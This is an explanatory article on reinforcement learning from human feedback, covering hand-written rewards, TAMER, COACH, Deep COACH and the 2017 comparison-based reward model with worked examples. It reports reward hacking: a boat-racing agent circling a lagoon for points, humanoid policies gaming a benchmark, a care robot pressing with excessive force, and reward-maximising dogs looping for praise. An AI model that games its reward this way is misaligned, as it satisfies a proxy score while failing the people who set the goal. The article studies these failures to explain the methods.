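# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning a reward function from human judgements

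## What is a reward function, and why learn it from people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an artificial agent on a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent is trained to behave in ways the model predicts people will rate highly. Researchers first developed these methods on simulated robots and video games. The methods became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts them at the core of the shift that turned language models from academic experiments into a general-purpose technology.

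### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent, which could be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model, observes its situation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new situation, the agent receives a reward that may be positive, negative or zero, and the cycle repeats. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is now usually a neural network, and it normally assigns probabilities to actions instead of fixing on one. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action.

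The agent learns to maximise the sum of rewards over a whole run, not just the next reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this sum, called the return, as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can therefore be the right one if it leads to reward later. Training uses no other information about the designer's wishes, so it has no way of finding anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward function.

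Two more quantities, value and advantage, come up constantly. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) defines both in the standard way. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy. The advantage of an action is the return expected from taking that action and then following the policy, minus the value of the situation. It measures how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average.

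Suppose a table-cleaning robot comes to a cup. It can lift the cup and wipe underneath, for an average total reward of 10, or wipe around it, for an average of 2. The current policy lifts the cup one time in four.

- The value of the situation is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.
- The advantage of lifting is 10 − 4 = +6.
- The advantage of wiping around is 2 − 4 = −2.

Many training algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that after some training the robot lifts the cup three times in four. The value is now 8, the advantage of lifting has shrunk to +2, and the advantage of wiping around has dropped to −6. The advantages have changed because the robot now lifts the cup more often, even though the reward function and the results of each action are the same as before.

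### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

In research environments, somebody has usually already written the reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a standard simulated walking robot, which combines bonuses for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort. Writing such a function is feasible because the simulator can measure forward movement directly.

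Writing a reward function for cleaning a table is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses this as its example of a task with no obvious reward function, since the reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensors. One could reward the robot for leaving fewer crumbs visible in the camera image, but a robot that swept the crumbs onto the floor or dropped a cloth over them would then score as well as one that cleaned the table. Christiano and colleagues expect that an agent trained on a simple approximation will usually optimise the formula without satisfying the person.

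OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known documented case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players race round a course but earn points only for hitting targets along the way. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

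If the designers had rewarded only the finish, the agent might have learned little, because an untrained agent steering at random may hardly ever finish, and it gets no signal until it does. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards to lead the agent along, a practice known as reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) interprets the boat race as a case of this, in which the points for targets along the route changed which policy was best. People who write rewards by hand use trial and error to find a workable compromise between being faithful to the goal and being easy to learn from.

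Language models now do much of that searching. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, a policy trains on it, and the language model revises the code based on the result. These rewards typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmark scores, but the benchmark score is often itself a hand-written reward. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and two of the researchers, serving as raters, found all nine unnatural. To check that this was not just a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with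 over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The human study was tiny, but that much force is unacceptable whatever the sample size. Automating the search has made rewards much easier to produce but has done little to ensure that they reward the right behaviour.

### Three ways to avoid writing the reward

The first alternative is imitation. A person performs the task, and supervised learning trains a policy to copy what they do in each situation. OpenAI noted that this would probably have fixed the boat's behaviour, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to complete the course. But the person has to be able to do the task well using the agent's body or controls. Yu and colleagues point out that an imitating agent may act irrationally where the human examples are missing or poor, and that it lacks the trial and error through which reinforcement learning can surpass human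 performance.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. This is appealing because a goal carries over to new circumstances better than a habit does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings of human drivers how much weight to put on different features of good driving. Once those weights are fixed, the car can use ordinary reinforcement learning to work out what to do.

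Demonstrated behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy: any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. Their heuristic was to prefer the reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods choose among reward functions differently, but they all need some criterion beyond the demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues also object on practical grounds that behaviour learned from demonstrations struggles to surpass the demonstrator's, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

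The third route is to let the agent act and have a person judge what it did. The judgement may be "good" or "bad", a score, or a choice between two attempts. This asks much less of the person. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can only "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it", such as controlling a robot with many joints and a shape nothing like a human body. Most people could tell whether the robot had made a table cleaner, but hardly anyone could steer it through the cleaning joint by joint.

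Judges also see mistakes that no competent person would make, because they watch what the agent actually does. In the boat race, good demonstrators finish the course, so their recordings don't show the lagoon or provide any evidence that circling in it is bad. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback from judges might have stopped the circling.

Learning a reward function from people still requires them to recognise good behaviour, which they can't do if the signs of it aren't in what they see. In the 2026 reward-design study, raters watched videos and judged whether a policy had completed its task. Their verdicts agreed well with the benchmark on simulated arm tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but much less on care-robot tasks (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26). Some of that gap may come from flaws in the benchmark, since the humanoid rewards were easily gamed.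 But contact force doesn't show on video, and the speed of a flailing robot is hard to estimate by eye.

### Why a model stands in for the person

Training takes too many steps for a person to supply the reward at each one, although that would be the simplest way to use human judgement. In the Atari video-game experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each training run lasted 50 million timesteps, at about 15 timesteps per second of play. One agent learning one game therefore produced about 926 hours of footage, which would take a person 23 working weeks to watch. Judging each step separately, at three seconds each, would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

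The solution is to collect human judgements on a small sample of the agent's experience and fit a reward model to them. This model is a reward function learned from the judgements, usually a neural network. It then scores every step of the agent's experience, as fast as the computer runs. In the same experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons between clips under two seconds long, which took roughly five hours of human work per game. The clips covered well under 1 percent of what the agent did.

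Kaufmann and colleagues list other benefits of splitting the job in two. Fitting a reward model to judgements is ordinary supervised learning, so the standard tools apply. Researchers can test the reward model separately from the agent. The agent can also keep practising on experience that nobody has judged, while the labellers, the people who give the judgements, work at their own pace or stop for the day.

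One drawback is that for more than 99 percent of its experience, the agent is trained on a guess about what a person would have said. Lambert describes the resulting signal as at best a proxy for the real objective. The points in the boat race were also a proxy. The hope is that the learned reward is a better one, because it comes from judgements of actual behaviour and people can keep correcting it as the behaviour changes. Learning it can also still take a lot of human work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls learning a reward entirely from preferences "potentially data intensive" and proposes a compromise, in which a person writes a rough reward by hand and human preferences are then used to repair it.

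### What counts as reinforcement learning from human feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later, with work on language models. Christiano and colleagues, whom later authors often cite as the starting point of RLHF, used the older term.

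In the narrow sense, RLHF means learning a reward model from human judgements and then optimising a policy against it by reinforcement learning. Lambert's basic recipe for language models has three steps, because the model must first learn to follow a user's questions. The second step is to collect human preference data and train a reward model on it, and the third is reinforcement learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. This includes methods with no reward model, such as those that adjust the policy directly from a trainer's signals or from comparisons. It excludes human hints that only help an agent reach a goal somebody has already specified, and pure imitation, where nobody judges the agent's own behaviour. Filtered supervised finetuning, which trains a model to reproduce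 only the outputs that people rated highly, is a borderline case, because human judgements determine what the model learns but the training step itself is imitation. A program that checks answers automatically falls outside the definition, since no person judges the output.

Everyday usage is looser still. According to Lambert, soon after ChatGPT came out, people used "RLHF" for all of post-training, meaning everything done to a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert now divides post-training into finetuning on example answers, finetuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and places RLHF in the second group. Because usage varies, a claim that RLHF made a model more helpful or more verbose may describe the effect of a learned reward or of finetuning on a few thousand well-chosen example answers.

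## What does a trainer's "good" or "bad" tell a learning agent?

The most direct way to teach an agent by human judgement is to watch it act and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". Researchers have trained prosthetic-arm controllers, chat-room programs and small robots like this. But a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number with a definite meaning, and a key press doesn't come with one. Suppose the table-cleaning robot lifts the cup to wipe underneath, and its trainer presses "good". There are at least three ways to read the press:

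- **Reward.** The press is worth +1, and the robot should collect as many presses as it can over the whole run.
- **Lasting verdict.** Lifting is the right thing to do with a cup, however often the robot already does it.
- **Advantage.** Lifting is better than what the robot usually does with a cup. Once it always lifts, the same action earns no further praise.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that each interpretation leads to a different learning method. An agent that interprets the signal in a way its trainer didn't intend can learn to avoid the goal it is supposed to reach.

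### Going in circles for praise

The obvious first approach is to treat the trainer's feedback as reward, because standard algorithms then work unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe one such system, in which a person gave rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. The agent learned useful behaviour while the feedback was consistent, but did worse when it became inconsistent.

Even consistent feedback can go wrong if it contains a positive reward cycle, a series of steps that returns the agent to its starting point with a net gain. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people create such cycles by asking 39 participants to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without stepping in the garden. Each participant saw 24 single steps, covering every possible move, and responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through doing nothing,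 to a few treats. The researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1 and added them up along a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

A dog that maximised its long-run reward would have no reason to enter the house. If it got four praises worth +0.5 and two scoldings worth −0.5 on each lap, it would gain 1 point per lap for as long as it kept walking. Entering the house would earn it a treat worth at most 1 point and end the game.

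The trainers seem to have understood that praise and scolding add up, since 92 percent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Yet only one of them gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising dog. Seventeen mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so a reward maximiser could have earned praise by pacing back and forth. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Their praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but stayed positive, and on the last day the feedback from 24 of them still added up to a positive total for the loop.

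Unlike those dogs, which followed a script, the agents in Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015) learned from their trainers' feedback. The main task was to guide a simulated robot through a grid of 30 squares to a goal 19 steps away. Knox and Stone varied the discount factor γ, the weight on later rewards. Performance was best at low values of γ and fell sharply as γ approached 1. They found that 86.6 percent of trainers had created positive cycles, and that the far-sighted agents that did well had the trainers who gave the most negative feedback. An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next reward, so it won't accept a negative reward now to reach praise later in the cycle.

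Knox and Stone also found a remedy that keeps the agent far-sighted. In the original task, reaching the goal ended the episode and cut off all further praise. When they instead sent the robot back to the start and let the rewards keep adding up, it performed well at every γ below 1. There was some evidence that the far-sighted agents had learned where the goal was rather than a particular route to it, which would help if someone blocked the route. But the robot was recalculating the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, and performance fell again with an algorithm that mostly updated the squares near the robot, as many algorithms for larger problems do. Reading praise as reward can work, but so far the evidence comes from very small worlds.

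### TAMER: praise as a lasting verdict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a method in which the agent doesn't add up future feedback. They reasoned that an attentive trainer considers where an action leads before judging it, so the agent can treat each signal as a label on what it has just done.

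A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in situation s. At each time step it does the following:

1. It checks for feedback since the last step. If there is none, it leaves the model alone, because a silent trainer may have looked away or stopped training.
2. If there is feedback h, it subtracts the model's prediction from h and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
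3. It observes the new situation, predicts the feedback for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Ĥ is a reward model used with a discount factor of γ = 0. The agent normally needs no random exploration, because a trainer who keeps punishing an unwanted action will eventually push that action's predicted reward below that of some alternative.

Human reaction time complicates the second step. In one test task the agent acted every 0.15 seconds, so it had already started a later action by the time a key press arrived. Knox and Stone spread each signal over recent actions according to the probability that the trainer meant each one. For this task, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives just as a time step ends, the action that began 0.3 seconds earlier gets 25 percent of the credit, the two before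 it get 37.5 percent each, and the latest action gets none.

TAMER agents learned quickly, but other methods eventually caught up or did better. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. A method that learned without a trainer took 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most TAMER trainers gave up by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In the other task, a simulated car had to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. TAMER agents beat a well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts, and then the algorithm caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

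This version of TAMER predicted feedback from a weighted sum of features, which is too simple a model for raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The difficulty was that deep networks usually need far more data than a person can provide in one sitting. They dealt with this in two ways:

- **Pretraining.** Before any person was involved, a network learned to compress two game images (51,200 numbers) into 100 numbers from which it could reconstruct them. Human feedback then only had to train a small network on top.
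- **Reuse.** The agent stored all the feedback it received and kept learning from it. It ran an update on stored feedback every 10 time steps, whereas people gave a new signal about every 25.

The training error for each pair of an action and a signal is w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)², where w is the probability that the trainer meant the signal for that action. Warnell and colleagues allowed for delays of up to 4 seconds between the action and the signal.

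Nine people practised Bowling for ten minutes and then each trained an agent for fifteen. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed, and earlier work had found that those two still played badly after 50 to 100 million steps. Bowling does favour human trainers, because the game rarely gives points, while a person can judge the bowler's position before the ball is released.

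### The same step, praised and scolded

An agent can treat praise as a lasting judgement of its behaviour only if the trainer's standard stays the same. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but they hadn't tested this. Other researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as training goes on, which could be because their standards rise or because they get tired.

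MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these apart. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

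Each person then watched three scripted rounds and gave feedback after every step, on a slider from −50 (an electric shock) to +50 (treats). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route. Everyone saw the same first step in that round, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave for it.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
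|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. Tiredness can't explain why some trainers praised the step and others punished it, especially as they had all sat through the same number of rounds. The feedback depended on the policy the trainer thought the dog was following, so no fixed function of situation and action can reproduce it.

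It is less clear that people were reporting the advantage of the step. That reading fits the bad dog, whose step was an improvement, and the good dog, whose step was a lapse. But the alright dog did what it had always done, so the advantage of its step was zero, yet it received the harshest average feedback of the three, though its scores didn't differ reliably from the good dog's. Perhaps people lose patience with a dog that stays mediocre.

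### COACH: praise as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm on the advantage reading. They called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It starts from the policy gradient, a standard result that gives the direction in which to change a policy's parameters θ so as to raise its expected return:

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the change to θ that raises this probability fastest. Q(s, a) is the return expected from taking the action and then following the policy, and d(s) weights each situation by how often the agent encounters it.

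Two steps turn this into a usable update. The probabilities in any situation always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and the gradients ∇π(s, a) add up to zero across the actions. Subtracting the same number from every Q(s, a) in a situation therefore changes nothing. If that number is the value of the situation, what remains is the advantage A(s, a). The agent also doesn't have to work out the sums, because by acting it already samples situations and actions at the right rates. It can update after each action, dividing by π(s, a) so that common actions don't count for more just because they come up more often:

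Δθ = α × A(s, a) × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α sets the size of the step. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second learned component, the critic, estimates the advantage from rewards. COACH has no critic and puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Praise makes the action more likely, scolding makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

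If trainers do report advantages, two of their habits make sense. One is that they praise an action less as the agent learns it. The advantage of lifting the cup fell from +6 to +2 as the cleaning robot lifted it more often, and it reaches zero once the robot always lifts. The trainer can therefore stop giving feedback without the robot unlearning anything.

The other habit is to praise an action early in training and scold it later. Suppose the robot can also slide the cup aside, for a return of 6, halfway between wiping around it (2) and lifting it (10). Sliding has an advantage of about +4 and deserves praise while the robot nearly always wipes around the cup, but its advantage falls to about −4 once the robot nearly always lifts the cup. Animal trainers work this way, rewarding rough approximations first and demanding more later. A TAMER model would have to change its prediction for sliding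 from positive to negative, and would be wrong until it did.

COACH is called "convergent" because, if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, it is an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm and converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The guarantee also holds for feedback equal to Q. But MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent to know its policy, and in practice can only estimate it by watching. The virtual-dog results also suggest that people's feedback doesn't quite match the advantage.

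Zhang and colleagues report that in MacGlashan and colleagues' tests with computer-generated feedback, convergence depended critically on the feedback being the kind the algorithm assumes. Some trainers praise correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mostly punish. In one study, experimenters could change what a trainer's silence meant just by changing the instructions.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

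MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, but people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. By then the robot had made 6 to 24 more decisions. COACH therefore applied each signal to the decision made six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds back, and used an eligibility trace to apply it to earlier decisions too.

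An eligibility trace is a running record of recent decisions. At every step, the algorithm multiplies the old trace by a number λ below 1 and adds ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) for the newest eligible decision. When feedback f arrives, the algorithm changes the parameters by α × f × trace, so the feedback affects recent decisions more than older ones. The trainer had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, which halves a decision's weight in the trace about every half second. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve it, so pressing that button rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session.

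The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, each in under two minutes:

- **Push–pull:** approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** drive to the ball.
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- **Cylinder navigation:** drive to the cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4.

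TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the last two, which the trainer had built up from simpler ones. It tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues showed why with a test case. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay still by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, which added up to a large reward, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. After they praised it once for this, it drove forward.

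TAMER treated a single press as evidence that staying was worth less than the earlier burst of presses had suggested. Its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving forward, so the robot switched to driving forward. This can't happen in COACH, because any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

The setup of the comparison favoured COACH, though. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise over time, which is the habit TAMER handles worst. The researchers had also designed the image features by hand to pick out the colours of the ball and the cylinder.

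### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for hand-made features. Its agent learned from screen images of the video game Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, it used a pretrained network to compress the images and a store of past feedback to learn from repeatedly. Each stored item was a window of up to ten steps ending in a signal from the trainer. The method also kept the agent's action probabilities close to even, so that a few signals were enough to change what it did, because trainers who see no effect tend to get frustrated and quit.

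Reusing old feedback is hard to reconcile with the idea behind COACH. If praise means "better than what you usually do", it goes out of date as the agent improves. Arumugam and colleagues corrected for the current policy being more or less likely than the old one to choose a stored action, but this doesn't update the judgement itself. Praise for a half-right action therefore stays in the store after the agent has learned something better.

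The method worked on two simple tasks, with 10 to 15 minutes of training and fewer than a hundred feedback signals. The first was to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room, which both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to do reliably. The second was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned this, and although it occasionally cut across the middle, it nearly always corrected itself. Deep TAMER stopped frequently and in some runs permanently forgot what it had learned. Trainers gave Deep COACH less and less feedback as it improved. These results don't show how well an ordinary user would do, because the trainers were two of the researchers, there were only three runs of the second task, and the game ran at a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time to react.

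### Learning only while someone watches

COACH uses the trainer's signals to change the policy directly, without learning a reward function. When training ends, the agent can keep acting but stops improving, because it has no way to score new behaviour.

That is acceptable for a robot that learns a behaviour in two minutes. Christiano and colleagues judged that it "appears to be infeasible" for Atari games, where an agent needs thousands of hours of experience to play well, and that it would take too much human time even for the simplest tasks in their experiments. Deep TAMER's success at Bowling shows that some Atari games need much less experience when a person guides the agent. But the trainer had to give a signal roughly every second, which no one could keep up for thousands of hours.

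Some researchers have tried to make feedback less tiring by reading it from the trainer's brain activity. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that use scalp electrodes to detect the brain's automatic response to seeing a mistake, which begins within about 0.3 seconds. The trainer no longer has to press anything but still has to watch the agent. The feedback is also noisier, because the classifier that decodes the brain signal makes errors.

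The agent can keep using TAMER's reward model after the trainer has left. But practising alone teaches the agent nothing new, because the model already gives the best action in every situation. To benefit from long practice without a trainer, an agent needs a learned reward that it adds up over time, but the dogs went round in circles because they added up people's praise.

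## How did the 2017 method learn a reward from comparisons of short clips?

A person comparing two clips of behaviour doesn't have to decide how much praise each one deserves. Many of the virtual-dog trainers praised a dog for pacing up and down the path as well as for entering the house. If asked which was better, they would presumably have picked entering the house. An agent that adds up a reward learned from such choices gains less by going in circles.

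In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to train deep neural networks. Other researchers had been training systems from comparisons since 2011, but on much smaller problems and mostly with a computer program making the comparisons instead of a person.

### Comparisons before deep learning

One early motive came from medicine, where training an agent to plan a patient's treatment requires somebody to put a number on the patient's death. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, note that the number is fairly arbitrary and that its effect on the learned treatment is hard to predict without trial and error. One of the two groups that started the field therefore had its agent rank actions instead. The agent tried each action in a simulator, followed its current policy to the end, and compared the results. But Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli,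 in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, point out that this method didn't ask an expert and still relied on a known reward function.

The other group wanted to program swarms of small robots. Nobody could write a reward for a single robot or show it what to do, but an expert could tell a better performance from a worse one. *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), proposed a loop in which the robot performs a whole run, the expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the robot fits a scoring rule to the rankings. The robot then uses the rule to search for a better policy to show next.

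The robot grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster. A run's score was a weighted sum of those shares. If one cluster had a weight of 2 and another a weight of −1, a run that spent 70 percent of its time in the first and 30 percent in the second would score 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The robot derived these features from its own readings, although Christiano and colleagues later described the features in this line of work as hand-coded.

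In a simulated maze, the robot reached its target after showing an average of 39 runs to the expert, a program that chose whichever run got closer to the target or reached it sooner. Without the learned scoring rule, the robot needed to show 140 runs.

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) improved how the agent chose which run to show for ranking. Many sets of weights fit a handful of rankings, so the agent considered all of them and looked for the run most likely to beat its best so far. They tested it on a simulated cancer treatment and on the car between two hills that Knox and Stone had used for TAMER, again with a program doing the ranking. In both tasks, the agent needed about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration.

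Ranking whole runs is hard for a human judge, who has to watch a long performance and then give a single verdict. According to the 2014 work, long demonstrations make mistakes more likely, and its learner included a model of those mistakes. Its simulated users always answered correctly when two runs differed by a wide margin, and sometimes answered incorrectly when the runs were close. In a small grid world, simulated users made more mistakes when the learner underestimated their reliability, because it then improved more slowly and kept showing them poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

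Also in 2012, Wilson and colleagues used pairs of short clips, most of them ten steps long, with both clips in a pair starting from the same situation. Their method assumed that the judge had a target policy in mind and preferred the clip closer to what that policy would have done. It kept a collection of candidate policies that fitted the answers so far. It could choose a question by finding a situation in which two candidates behaved very differently. A slower way was to pick the question whose answer was expected to change its estimate of the target policy the most. On the car task, 50 comparisons chosen the slower way worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

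However, the judge in these experiments was a program that already had the target policy. The learner also had to be able to start the simulator in any situation it chose, and Akrour and colleagues objected that this takes expert knowledge of which situations are interesting. The tasks were also small. A situation in the car task consists of two numbers, the car's position and speed, whereas an Atari screen has thousands of pixels.

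### Acting, asking and fitting

The system that Christiano and colleagues built has two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model r̂(o, a), which assigns a number to each observation o and action a. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this experience and shows them to a labeller.
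3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

No process waits for the others, so the reward function changes while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient algorithms because these work well with a changing reward. On the robot tasks, they used a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They also added a small bonus for varied behaviour so that the agent would keep exploring as the reward changed. Otherwise, they kept settings that already worked well for ordinary reinforcement learning.

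The labeller sees two clips, each between one and two seconds long, and has four possible answers. The system records each answer as a pair of weights:

| Answer | Weight on clip 1 | Weight on clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 1 | 0 |
| Clip 2 is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can't tell | (discarded) | (discarded) |

The two clips usually start from different situations, because the researchers didn't assume that they could restart the environment wherever they liked. One clip may therefore look better only because the agent was already doing well when it began. To deal with this, the researchers told labellers to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. In the Atari games, labellers were told to ignore whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level. They also had to play each game for five minutes before judging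 clips from it.

The instructions explained what counted as good in each task, sometimes in detail. In one task, a robot arm had to reach for a dot. Labellers were told to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout over one in which it was near the dot for part of the time and far away for the rest, which amounts to a penalty that grows faster than the distance. On the benchmark tasks, the labellers were therefore conveying a goal the researchers had already defined. This was reasonable for a test, since the researchers needed a known score to check the results against, but it doesn't show how well the method works when labellers have to decide for themselves what is good.

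### From choices to numbers

To learn from a choice, the reward model has to predict it. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for scoring items from paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

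Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so P depends only on the difference between the sums. P is 0.5 when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as R₁ − R₂ increases. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

The formula treats all moments in a clip as equally important, and assumes that people choose by the total reward within the clip, which later researchers have questioned. It also implies that labellers practically never get an obvious case wrong. Real labellers do slip, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are coin flips. The prediction becomes

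P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

The reward model is then trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the labeller chose. For one comparison with weights μ₁ and μ₂, it is

loss = −μ₁ ln P′ − μ₂ ln(1 − P′)

Suppose the agent is playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game. In clip 1 it knocks the ball past its opponent, and in clip 2 the ball just goes back and forth. The reward model's predictions add up to 1.0 for clip 1 and 0 for clip 2.

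- The Bradley–Terry probability for clip 1 is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1) = 0.731.
- With the error term, it is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.
- If the labeller picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345.
- If the labeller picks clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.292 = 1.231.
- If the labeller calls it a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.788.

Training then changes the network to reduce the loss. If the labeller picked clip 1, R₁ goes up and R₂ goes down. If the labeller picked clip 2, the sums move the other way, and the push is about 2.4 times as strong because the network had given that choice a lower probability.

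The error term matters most when the model is confident. If the sums differed by 10 and the labeller hit the wrong key, the loss would be 10 without the error term but only 3 with it. A single mistaken label therefore distorts an otherwise accurate reward model much less.

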